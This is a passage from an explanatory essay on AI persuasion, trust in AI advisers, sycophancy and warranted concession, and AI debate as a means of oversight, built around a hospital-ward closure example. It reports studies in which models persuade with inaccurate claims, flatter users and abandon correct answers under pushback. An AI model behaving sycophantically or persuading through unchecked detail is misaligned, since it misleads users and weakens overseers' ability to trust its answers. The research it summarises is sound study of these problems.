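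Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the original conversation.

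### Why details persuade when nobody can check them

Listeners in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, and their data can't distinguish between them:

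- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener.
- Listeners treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Details may also persuade because they suggest that the speaker has looked something up. Most people would hesitate to invent a figure such as "19 of the 30", but a language model can produce it as easily as the word "most", so the figure isn't evidence that a survey was done.

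Without a source, the resident should be less confident in the detailed claim than in the vaguer one. "19 of the 30 staff plan to leave" can't be more probable than "most of the staff plan to leave", because the second is true whenever the first is. If she finds the detailed version more believable, she is treating the figure as evidence of a source that the model hasn't given.

She also has too little time to check. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take over an hour, while the conversations with models and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Detail helps a listener who checks, because a call to the ward manager could refute "19 of the 30" more decisively than it could refute a vague claim about low morale. One or two claims that matter to the conclusion are worth checking even if the rest are not.

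A list of accurate claims can still be one-sided if the model chose them to support closing a hospital ward, so a reader can learn little about the ward from the list's length.

### Advisers with good and bad records

People often use the same assistant for months, so they might learn when not to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

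In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth and final conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
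|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied much less on advisers that had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much they relied on an adviser. The unhelpful adviser's lead in Experiment 3, 48 per cent against 38, was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive.

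The percentages vary between experiments partly because the final questions were different. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and around 40 per cent of participants in Experiment 1 would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. The 67 per cent is therefore the share of participants whom the adviser talked out of a correct belief. It was sensible to trust an adviser who had been right four times out of four, but that trust made these participants easier to mislead on the fifth question.

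Experiment 3 included advisers that stated an answer without any conversation. With feedback, 25 per cent of participants adopted the false answer after helpful hints and 6 per cent after unhelpful ones. Advisers that conversed were much more persuasive, but a good record had a similar effect with or without conversation. Participants may have learned that the adviser's answers tended to be right without developing personal trust in it.

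Trust in the models started high. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation of Experiment 4, participants followed its advice 83 per cent of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50 per cent of the time if it was human. Across all conversations in that experiment, the figures were 83 and 65 per cent. Bad feedback lowered trust in the models, but good feedback could raise it only a little because it was already high.

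Participants sometimes followed advice they distrusted. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61 per cent still adopted its final answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who reported more expertise in a subject were not. Models that flattered participants persuaded them more often, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random.

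Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers and held all five conversations in one session, so people might learn faster when more is at stake. But people rarely get prompt feedback outside a laboratory, and feedback on a forecast such as P1 would take ten years.

### When true claims persuade better

A false answer can be hard to defend. Models conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 per cent of conversations.

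To measure this advantage for true answers, the researchers combined the first and final conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. When a model disagreed with a participant, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time with a true answer and 71 per cent of the time with a false one. The gap was about one percentage point for participants who were initially 50 per cent confident and about 17 points for those who were initially 90 per cent confident.

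Most of that difference came from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimated chance that a model would talk them out of it fell from 82 to 60 per cent. For people who started with a wrong answer, the chance that a model would correct them fell only from 83 to 77 per cent over the same range of confidence.

True answers also had this advantage over false ones only when there was a conversation. Over the first four questions of Experiment 3, without feedback, models that conversed with participants persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with a true answer and 48 per cent of those who disagreed with a false one. When models gave only hints, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. Hearing an adviser's reasons apparently helps people find the flaws in them.

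These conditions limit the advantage's usefulness. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask models about subjects they don't know well, where the advantage disappeared. And a model arguing for a true answer is usually arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, which may explain part of the advantage. If its training had taught it a falsehood, it could argue more persuasively for the falsehood instead.

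### Persuasion without instructions

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in models' answers to ordinary requests for information or advice. They took questions from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. Another model then labelled the techniques in each answer.

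Models that had not been told to persuade used at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 answers, compared with 63 per cent of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 69 per cent of the models' answers and 23 per cent of the human replies. People used negative emotion and personal experience more than the models did. In conversations about mental health, models used more encouragement, which appeared in 53 per cent of answers.

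The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any helpful answer will contain a persuasive technique if giving a reason counts as one. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of a technique doesn't show that it persuades anyone, and they also simulated the users. But the audit does show that, even without instructions to persuade, models use facts and reasoning, the approach that worked best in the political experiments.

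Telling the models to persuade made their answers more one-sided. Logical appeals became somewhat more common, and framing, which presents information in a way that favours one view, rose by 18 percentage points. Invitations to reflect fell by about the same amount and almost disappeared. Someone who asks a model for "the case for closure" may therefore get less encouragement to reflect than someone who asks whether the ward should close.

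### Whether persuasion is a sign of quality

Persuasiveness could still be some evidence that an argument is good. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier holds that people compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. If so, bad arguments should usually fail to persuade them. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), conversations with a model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Good evidence apparently persuaded people who might have seemed unwilling to change their minds. The advantage for true answers among confident participants also suggests that good arguments tend to be more persuasive.

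The conspiracy result shows that good arguments can persuade, but it doesn't rule out that bad ones can too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So if we know only that a model changed someone's mind about a conspiracy, we can't tell whether the evidence supported the change.

The trust experiments support part of Mercier's view. Participants often resisted false answers when they had relevant knowledge, and they trusted bad advisers less once they had feedback. But without feedback, they didn't become warier of an adviser whose false answers they had just resisted. Participants were more vigilant about individual claims than about their source, and their vigilance depended on knowledge that people often lack when they consult a model.

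Experiment 4 gives a rough measure of how strongly being persuaded of an answer indicates that it is true. Human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of participants when arguing for true answers and 33 per cent when arguing for false ones. If they argue for each equally often, about 66 per cent of the people they persuade end up with the right answer (0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.33)). GPT-5 persuaded 78 per cent when arguing for true answers and 63 per cent when arguing for false ones, so the same calculation gives about 55 per cent, little better than a coin toss. The model's smaller advantage for true answers could be due to chance.

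In practice, models' answers about everyday facts are usually correct, so most people they convince of such facts will be right. This is because the models are accurate, not because feeling convinced is a reliable sign of truth. If a model convinced the ward manager that P3 is true, that would be some evidence for P3, because she sees her staff every day. If it convinced the resident, that would be hardly any evidence.

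## Sycophancy and warranted concession

Suppose the resident isn't convinced and tells the model, "I don't think the ward should close." The model replies that this is a fair point and that, on reflection, the ward should stay open. She gave it no information about births, staff or journeys, so its new answer gives her no more reason to keep the ward open than she had before.

Sycophancy is shifting a stated view towards a user's by more than the user's evidence warrants. It makes survival under challenge a less reliable test of an argument. If a model abandons an argument when somebody objects, the argument may be bad, or the model may give way to any objection. If a second model judges the exchange, it may accept a bad objection because someone insisted, and a verdict that depends on who objected last is of little use. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that nine frontier models acting as judges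 changed between 25 and 71 per cent of their verdicts under scripted pushback, mostly moving away from the correct label where there was one. The rates may be high partly because the researchers chose cases on which judges were likely to be unsure, and the direction may partly reflect that a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones to change.

A model that never conceded anything would keep its position under every challenge, which would be just as uninformative. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models as aids to legal decisions, notes that human judges are bad at their job if they ignore compelling arguments or always agree with the latest one. The resident needs a model that makes warranted concessions, which are changes of position that the objection justifies.

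### The same objection in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models are more likely to accept a counterargument when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects, and selected those on which another model had given a different answer. The model being tested was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

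The researchers then presented the other model's answer and reasoning in two ways. In the follow-up setting, it arrived as the user's next message. In the side-by-side setting, the model saw the question and both answers in one message and chose the more accurate answer. Kim and Khashabi used three measures:

- **Overall adoption** is the share of all cases in which the model ends up with the rival answer.
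- **Adoption when right** is the same share among cases in which the model's original answer was correct.
- **Adoption when wrong** is the share among cases in which the original answer was incorrect.

The table gives all three as percentages, with the follow-up figure first and the side-by-side figure second.

| Model | When right | When wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 / 22.3 | 45.6 / 41.1 | 36.5 / 31.7 |
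| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 / 13.4 | 49.0 / 39.7 | 36.2 / 26.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 / 16.3 | 48.1 / 39.7 | 34.4 / 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 / 56.1 | 80.3 / 73.6 | 74.6 / 66.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 / 35.7 | 46.6 / 54.5 | 37.6 / 46.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 / 43.4 | 91.6 / 69.7 | 86.0 / 56.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 / 25.7 | 80.6 / 55.6 | 65.1 / 40.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 / 35.5 | 89.1 / 71.3 | 77.9 / 53.4 |
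| Average | 45.2 / 31.1 | 66.4 / 55.7 | 56.1 / 43.6 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up, although for DeepSeek V3 the difference could be due to chance. Since the rival reasoning was the same in both settings, its quality can't explain the gap.

The side-by-side setting made models less likely to accept counterarguments, whether good or bad. On average, they adopted the counterargument 14 points less often when they had been right and 11 points less often when they had been wrong. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model present both answers in a new session. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the improvement is modest.

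These averages also come from a sample in which the models were right only half the time. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a user challenges every answer with an argument for a different one. At the average follow-up rates, the challenges would correct about 7 answers in every 100 and spoil about 41. At the side-by-side rates, they would correct about 6 and spoil about 28. This is only an illustration, because real users challenge far fewer answers and the experiment used questions on which models disagreed. But it shows why frequent challenges can do more harm than good when a model is usually right.

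Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the follow-up. A formal message that gave the rival answer without reasoning persuaded the model 24 per cent of the time. The bare statement "The answer should be C" persuaded it 85 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the time when the model had been right. The researchers attribute this to the statement's casual, assertive style. It may also have worked because it reads like an instruction, whereas the formal messages included a request to take the model's own earlier analysis into account.

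The models responded somewhat to the quality of reasoning. In a sample of 319 cases, another model rated the rival reasoning slightly better on average when the first model had given way, and the original reasoning better when it hadn't. All eight models are now old, but how they gave way is still relevant. They seldom apologised, and they changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer, so a capitulation could look like a considered change of view. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) adds that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least likely to notice that the retraction is wrong.

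### Corrections and capitulations

Researchers often summarise sycophancy with a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model changes its answer after pushback. This rate doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, get 60 right, and change 30 answers when a user objects, giving both a flip rate of 30 per cent. The first changes 28 wrong answers and 2 right ones, and finishes with 86 right. The second changes 2 wrong answers and 28 right ones, and finishes with 34.

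Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measure two kinds of change in a model's answers. "Unsupported yielding" is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when a user disagrees without offering new information. "Rational updating" is the share of initially wrong answers it corrects when given relevant evidence, such as a reference note. A good model would score low on the first measure and high on the second.

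The researchers tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 71 per cent of its correct answers and updated on 61 per cent of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B yielded on 17 per cent and updated on 54 per cent. When they presented the same note as the user's own claim, all four models updated less often, and Qwen3-8B's update rate fell to 40 per cent. A model can therefore give too much weight to a user's disagreement and too little to the user's evidence.

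A model can also have a low flip rate because it resists correction. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash capitulated least but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 capitulated almost as rarely and accepted considerably more corrections, so it was better at distinguishing corrections from mere pressure.

Models also sometimes give in because they don't know the answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models conceded in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent of those about puzzles they couldn't. When two of the models used as much reasoning as possible, neither adopted an answer pushed on it in nearly 1,200 conversations. Extra reasoning is a good remedy when a model can work out the answer itself, but it had varying effects on questions of opinion and can't supply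 facts the model lacks.

Conceding can also be the right thing to do. Jones and colleagues report that models instructed to argue for false answers in the trust experiments conceded in 11.0 per cent of conversations when the participant initially disagreed, and in 2.6 per cent when the participant initially agreed. Disagreement made concession more likely, but the claims the models gave up were false. In 14 of 119 concessions, the model corrected a participant who already agreed with it, which is hard to explain as sycophancy.

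### Asserting a view and disputing an answer

How often a model concedes also depends on what the user says. Huang and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* with a procedure called SycoLens. They replayed a question, an answer and one scripted line from a user, then asked the model to answer again. Each replay had a matched control that omitted only the user's line. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

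The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback, and those changes would otherwise count as sycophancy. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without pushback up to about 26 per cent of the time.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories, asking whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. In some replays, the user either asserted the opposite verdict or disputed the answer without giving one. The table shows how much a fairly confident opinion and a mild dispute raised the flip rates of four models, in percentage points.

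| Model | User asserts the opposite view | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The order in which ten of the models ranked was similar across three versions of the opinion, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across three versions of the dispute, at 0.88. But the average correlation between an opinion ranking and a dispute ranking was −0.01, so knowing how much users' opinions affected a model was almost no help in predicting how it handled a user who merely disputed its answers.

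The answer format also mattered. When the models had to reply "yes" or "no", the correlation between the two kinds of ranking rose to 0.65. However, pushback also made models more likely to say "no" whatever the question, and an analysis less affected by this tendency gave a correlation of 0.34. Claims that one model is more sycophantic than another should therefore specify the kind of pushback and the answer format.

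An opposing opinion raised flip rates by about 40 points more on stories where a model's verdict already varied between runs than on stories where the model always gave the same verdict. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and its verdicts didn't change on either kind of story. The stories came with consensus verdicts, but Huang and Zhang didn't treat those as ground truth, so these results don't show which changes were improvements.

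Six of the models were given arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked its calculations much more often under most kinds of polite pushback, showing its working in 15 per cent of control replies and in 70 to 91 per cent of replies to four of the six polite lines. Between 85 and 94 per cent of those reworked replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing new working, and when faced with an opposing opinion it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

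A model can also hold firm without good reasons. When Huang and Zhang added a model's own rationale to its moral verdict, the effect of an opposing opinion fell by only about 3 points on average. Filler of the same length, with a claim of careful deliberation but no argument, produced much of the same reduction.

### Models against their own counterarguments

A statement such as "I think you're wrong" doesn't give the model an argument to assess. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of arguments without the user's disagreement. The researchers told seven models to write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered each question in a new session. If its answer was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer and asked it to answer again.

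The share of correct answers that models abandoned ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models may abandon fewer correct answers in normal use.

These changes don't quite fit the definition of sycophancy, because there was no user's view to move towards. They still show that a model can later be swayed by an argument it wrote. If the resident asked for the case for keeping the ward open, pasted it into a new conversation and saw the model drop its support for closure, she would mostly have learned that the model was easy to sway.

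Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Authorship was not a good reason to change an answer, since the model had written the argument on instruction. Longer arguments had no consistent effect. Two models changed their answers more often, while the flip rate for the three most stable models fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

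The flip rate varied widely by subject, averaging 20.9 per cent across the models for elementary mathematics and 80.8 per cent for moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct when answers depend on interpretation. The high rate for moral disputes is worrying for anyone who relies on a model to hold its position in a dispute about values, like the one over the ward.

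The experiment tested only answers that were correct at the start, so it can't show whether the models that kept their answers were good at recognising bad arguments or would have ignored good ones too.

### How far an objection should move confidence

Scoring a model's changes of answer by whether the new answer is correct has two drawbacks. Nobody has an answer key for the ward, and the evidence doesn't always support the correct answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) hold in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct.

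Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move someone's confidence. If *X* is a claim and *E* is the evidence, then:

*P*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *X*) × *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* | *X*) × *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* | not *X*) × *P*(not *X*)]

*P*(*X*) is the confidence in *X* before seeing the evidence *E*, and *P*(*X* | *E*) is the confidence afterwards. The likelihoods, *P*(*E* | *X*) and *P*(*E* | not *X*), are the chances of seeing the evidence if *X* is true and if it is false.

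Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident that closing the ward is right, and a local midwife objects. (The numbers are invented.) She would object 60 per cent of the time if closure were wrong and 30 per cent of the time if it were right. The model's confidence should become:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

The model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of closure. The objection is twice as likely if closure is wrong as if it is right, so it halves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

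If the model's confidence fell to 30 per cent instead, the drop would go well beyond the evidence. It would be warranted only if the midwife were more than nine times as likely to object if closure were wrong as if it were right. If the model's confidence stayed at 80 per cent, the model would be giving the objection too little weight. Both judgements hold whether or not closure is right.

The same reasoning applies to repeated pressure. If the midwife repeats her objection the next day, it should have almost no further effect, because she was going to hold the same view anyway. If a second midwife objects after reaching her view independently, the odds should halve again and confidence should fall to 50 per cent. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer asks it whether or not the answer is right, so the question should not change the model's confidence.

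A flip rate can't measure whether a concession is warranted. A model whose confidence in closure falls from 80 to 67 per cent still recommends it, so its warranted concession wouldn't count as a flip. A model that started at 60 per cent should fall to 43 per cent after the same objection and reverse its recommendation. Some of the extra movement that Huang and Zhang found on finely balanced stories may therefore have been reasonable.

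In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to test models without ground truth. They ask a model how confident it is in a claim, how likely some evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and how confident it is after seeing the evidence. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be, so researchers can check whether the model's answers are consistent.

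To measure sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues ask for the final figure in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion that the claim is true, and with the user's opinion that it is true. The difference between the second and third figures is the extra effect of the opinion coming from the user. They applied the test to moral judgements, judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures, and forecasts of how conversations would end.

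With one way of asking for probabilities, the extra effect was equivalent to a rise from 50 to about 52 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and from 50 to about 76 per cent for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. The models' answers were often inconsistent even when the prompt contained nobody's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's root-mean-square error was about 27 percentage points.

Because of such errors, sycophancy sometimes moved a model closer to the Bayesian answer. If a model had reacted too little to the evidence, pressure from a user whose view the evidence supported could correct part of the error. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't count this as better reasoning.

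Another weakness of the test is that its Bayesian answer is based on the separate evidence alone, so it gives the user's opinion no weight, even if the user knows something relevant. Comparing the user with a stranger corrects for this only when the two are equally well informed. A user who works on the ward, for example, should have more influence than a stranger. Treating the midwife's objection as the evidence, as in the example above, avoids the problem, but then someone has to supply likelihoods for the objection.

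### Resistance and responsiveness

Shapira and colleagues give a reason for caution about simply training models to resist pressure. They argue that deferring to a user's false belief is one case of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers in response to information in the conversation.

Researchers tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that included a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed the user's claim about equally often whether they expected the user or only an independent grader to see the answer. A wish for the user's approval therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the effect,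 although an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist credible sources. In a wider test, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and on those the claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21 per cent of cases and the credible source's in 27 per cent. Sonnet 5's figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections.

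Opus may have been more confident in its answers. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question and a source that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to about 68 per cent, so it should keep its answer. But differences in confidence between models can't explain why the same models followed credible sources less when the researchers instructed them to be less sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only users, yet the decline in following sources was closely correlated with the decline in following users (0.87).

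Two experiments on small open models suggest that sycophancy and warranted concession share a cause. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, targeting ones that supported sycophantic answers, and the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, its rate of unsupported yielding fell by 33 points, but its rate of rational updating fell by about 50.

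Training models for both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of sixteen combinations of model and question set. Grok 4.6 combined low capitulation with a fair number of corrections in the image tests, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. For now, a developer's claim to have reduced sycophancy is incomplete without a figure for how often the model still accepts good corrections.

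### Where the likelihoods come from

Bayes' rule can show that a concession is warranted only if the likelihoods are reasonable. Shapira and colleagues point out that these likelihoods are usually unknown in ordinary conversation, and they don't propose a general rule for how much a model should change its position. The 60 and 30 per cent in the midwife example were invented, and different figures would justify a different concession.

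Researchers can at least investigate a factual claim. If the question were whether closure would reduce deaths, they could look at earlier closures and compare how often midwives had objected to those that reduced deaths and those that didn't. They might find that midwives object to nearly every closure because closures threaten their jobs. If a midwife would object 95 per cent of the time when closure is wrong and 90 per cent when it is right, her objection should lower the model's confidence in closure only from 80 to 79 per cent. Her reasons could matter far more than the objection itself, particularly if she had seen a letter offering to lend midwives to the ward.

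A likelihood is harder to set for a question of value, such as P4, the claim that mothers' safety outweighs a short journey. Someone must say how often the midwife would object if P4 were false. Nobody can count past cases in which it was false, because no later event shows whether safety did outweigh convenience. Even a philosopher who believes in moral facts has no independent record of which people have been right about them.

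One response is to replace the question of value with a question of fact, such as whether most local mothers would accept a longer journey for a safer birth. The midwife has talked to hundreds of them, so her objection is evidence about what they would accept. But this answers only part of the original question, because the board still has to decide how to weigh the mothers' preferences against other people's interests.

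Atwell and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking the model for its own likelihoods, even on moral questions. This can reveal inconsistent answers, but a model with terrible values could still be perfectly consistent. A model that has already conceded could also give whatever likelihoods justify the concession. Researchers should therefore ask for them in a separate session, before showing the model the user's opinion.

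### A test for warranted concession

Even without likelihoods, the resident can check whether a concession follows from the content of an objection. She could go through four steps:

1. **Find out what the objection adds.** "The larger hospital has offered to lend midwives" is new information, and "the journey is harder for people without cars" is a reason that the model left out. "I disagree" is neither.
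2. **Remove the user.** She can put the original argument and the objection side by side in a new conversation, without saying which she prefers. She should do this several times, and also ask about the argument without the objection, because the answer may vary anyway.
3. **Reverse the user's view.** She can say that she supports closure and attribute the objection to a neighbour. If the model now dismisses the objection, her own view was probably the reason for the concession.
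4. **Compare the concession with the objection.** An offer of borrowed midwives weakens the inference from P3 to closure. It gives no reason to withdraw the forecast about births.

The second and third steps also work for questions of value, since fairness to people without cars should count equally whoever raises it. The test can't determine how much weight that consideration deserves. It also can't determine whether the hospital has really offered to lend midwives, so a good reply would make the concession conditional, saying that closure no longer follows if the offer is firm. Some of the hedging for which Claude lost marks under critical questions may have been this kind of conditional concession.

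Sometimes a model should withdraw a claim even though the user has added nothing. If the resident asks "Are you sure?" about P3, the model should admit that it has no information about the staff's plans. Her question only prompts the model to check its grounds, as Sonnet 4.6 did when it recalculated, and is not evidence that the staff will stay.

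## Whether the winning side of a debate is the true one

The resident could have one model argue for closing the ward and another argue against it, instead of finding her own objections as she has so far, and then decide which made the better case. Researchers call this AI debate, and study it mainly as a way for people or weaker models to supervise models that know more than they do. Researchers can also use it to test arguments directly, by holding debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the true side wins.

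### Why the truth might have an advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two models and a human judge. Each model states an answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and only one can win. Their case for expecting honest answers runs roughly as follows:

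1. A judge who can't work out the answer to a hard question can still settle a small enough dispute about it.
2. Debaters who disagree about the answer can narrow their disagreement to a dispute of that size.
3. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
4. A debater who wants to win will therefore do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible.
5. Training copies of a model against each other can find that strategy, or come close to it.

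Irving and colleagues call the third premise their central claim, and accept that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

Counting prime numbers shows how the second premise can work. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. The judge can't count them, so she asks Alice to split the total, and Alice answers that 95 are below 500 and 75 above. Bob knows that only 73 are above 500, so he challenges that figure and Alice has to split it again. Each time, Alice has to lie about one of the halves, and Bob points to that half. After about ten splits, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

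The theory behind this uses a formula. Let *q* be the question, and let *H* be the judge's procedure, which gives 1 if the judge sides with Alice. In a debate of two statements, Alice can be sure of winning if:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Alice can force a win in a two-statement debate if she has a statement *x* that beats every reply *y* Bob could make. Longer debates add more alternating statements. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who only checks one model's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real models don't play perfectly.

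### Evidence that nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues tested the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Liar can change the claim | Liar must commit to one claim |
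|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater had a clear advantage. When the liar had to keep to a single claim, that advantage roughly doubled with six pixels and tripled with four. This supports the earlier advice to check whether a model's replies defend its original argument or replace it.

The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. Irving and colleagues stress that debate depends on this restriction on lying. If two debaters disagree about whether a coin landed heads and nobody reveals the coin, the judge learns nothing useful from them. P3, the claim that most of the ward's staff plan to leave, is like the hidden coin, except that the debaters don't know whether it is true either.

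### Debates with known answers

In the standard experiment, researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign an answer to each debater. The judge, who doesn't know which is right, reads the debate and picks an answer. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. For further comparison, they often also measure accuracy under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

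Debates in which researchers can tell which side is right are the best available check on whether surviving a challenge is related to being true. When models answered critical questions about moral dilemmas, judges could rate their defences, but nobody could say whether the verdicts were right.

The design requires one debater to argue for something false. Henselmans and colleagues note that this makes the debater less persuasive and more likely to concede. Some of the true side's advantage may therefore come from models' tendency to defend falsehoods weakly, and a model that believed the false claim might do better.

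*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The paper's own debates, in which debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, worked better than consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later studies. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further. In the political conversations, where nobody argued back, some changes that made models more persuasive also made the models less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no information was hidden, judges didn't consistently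 do better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

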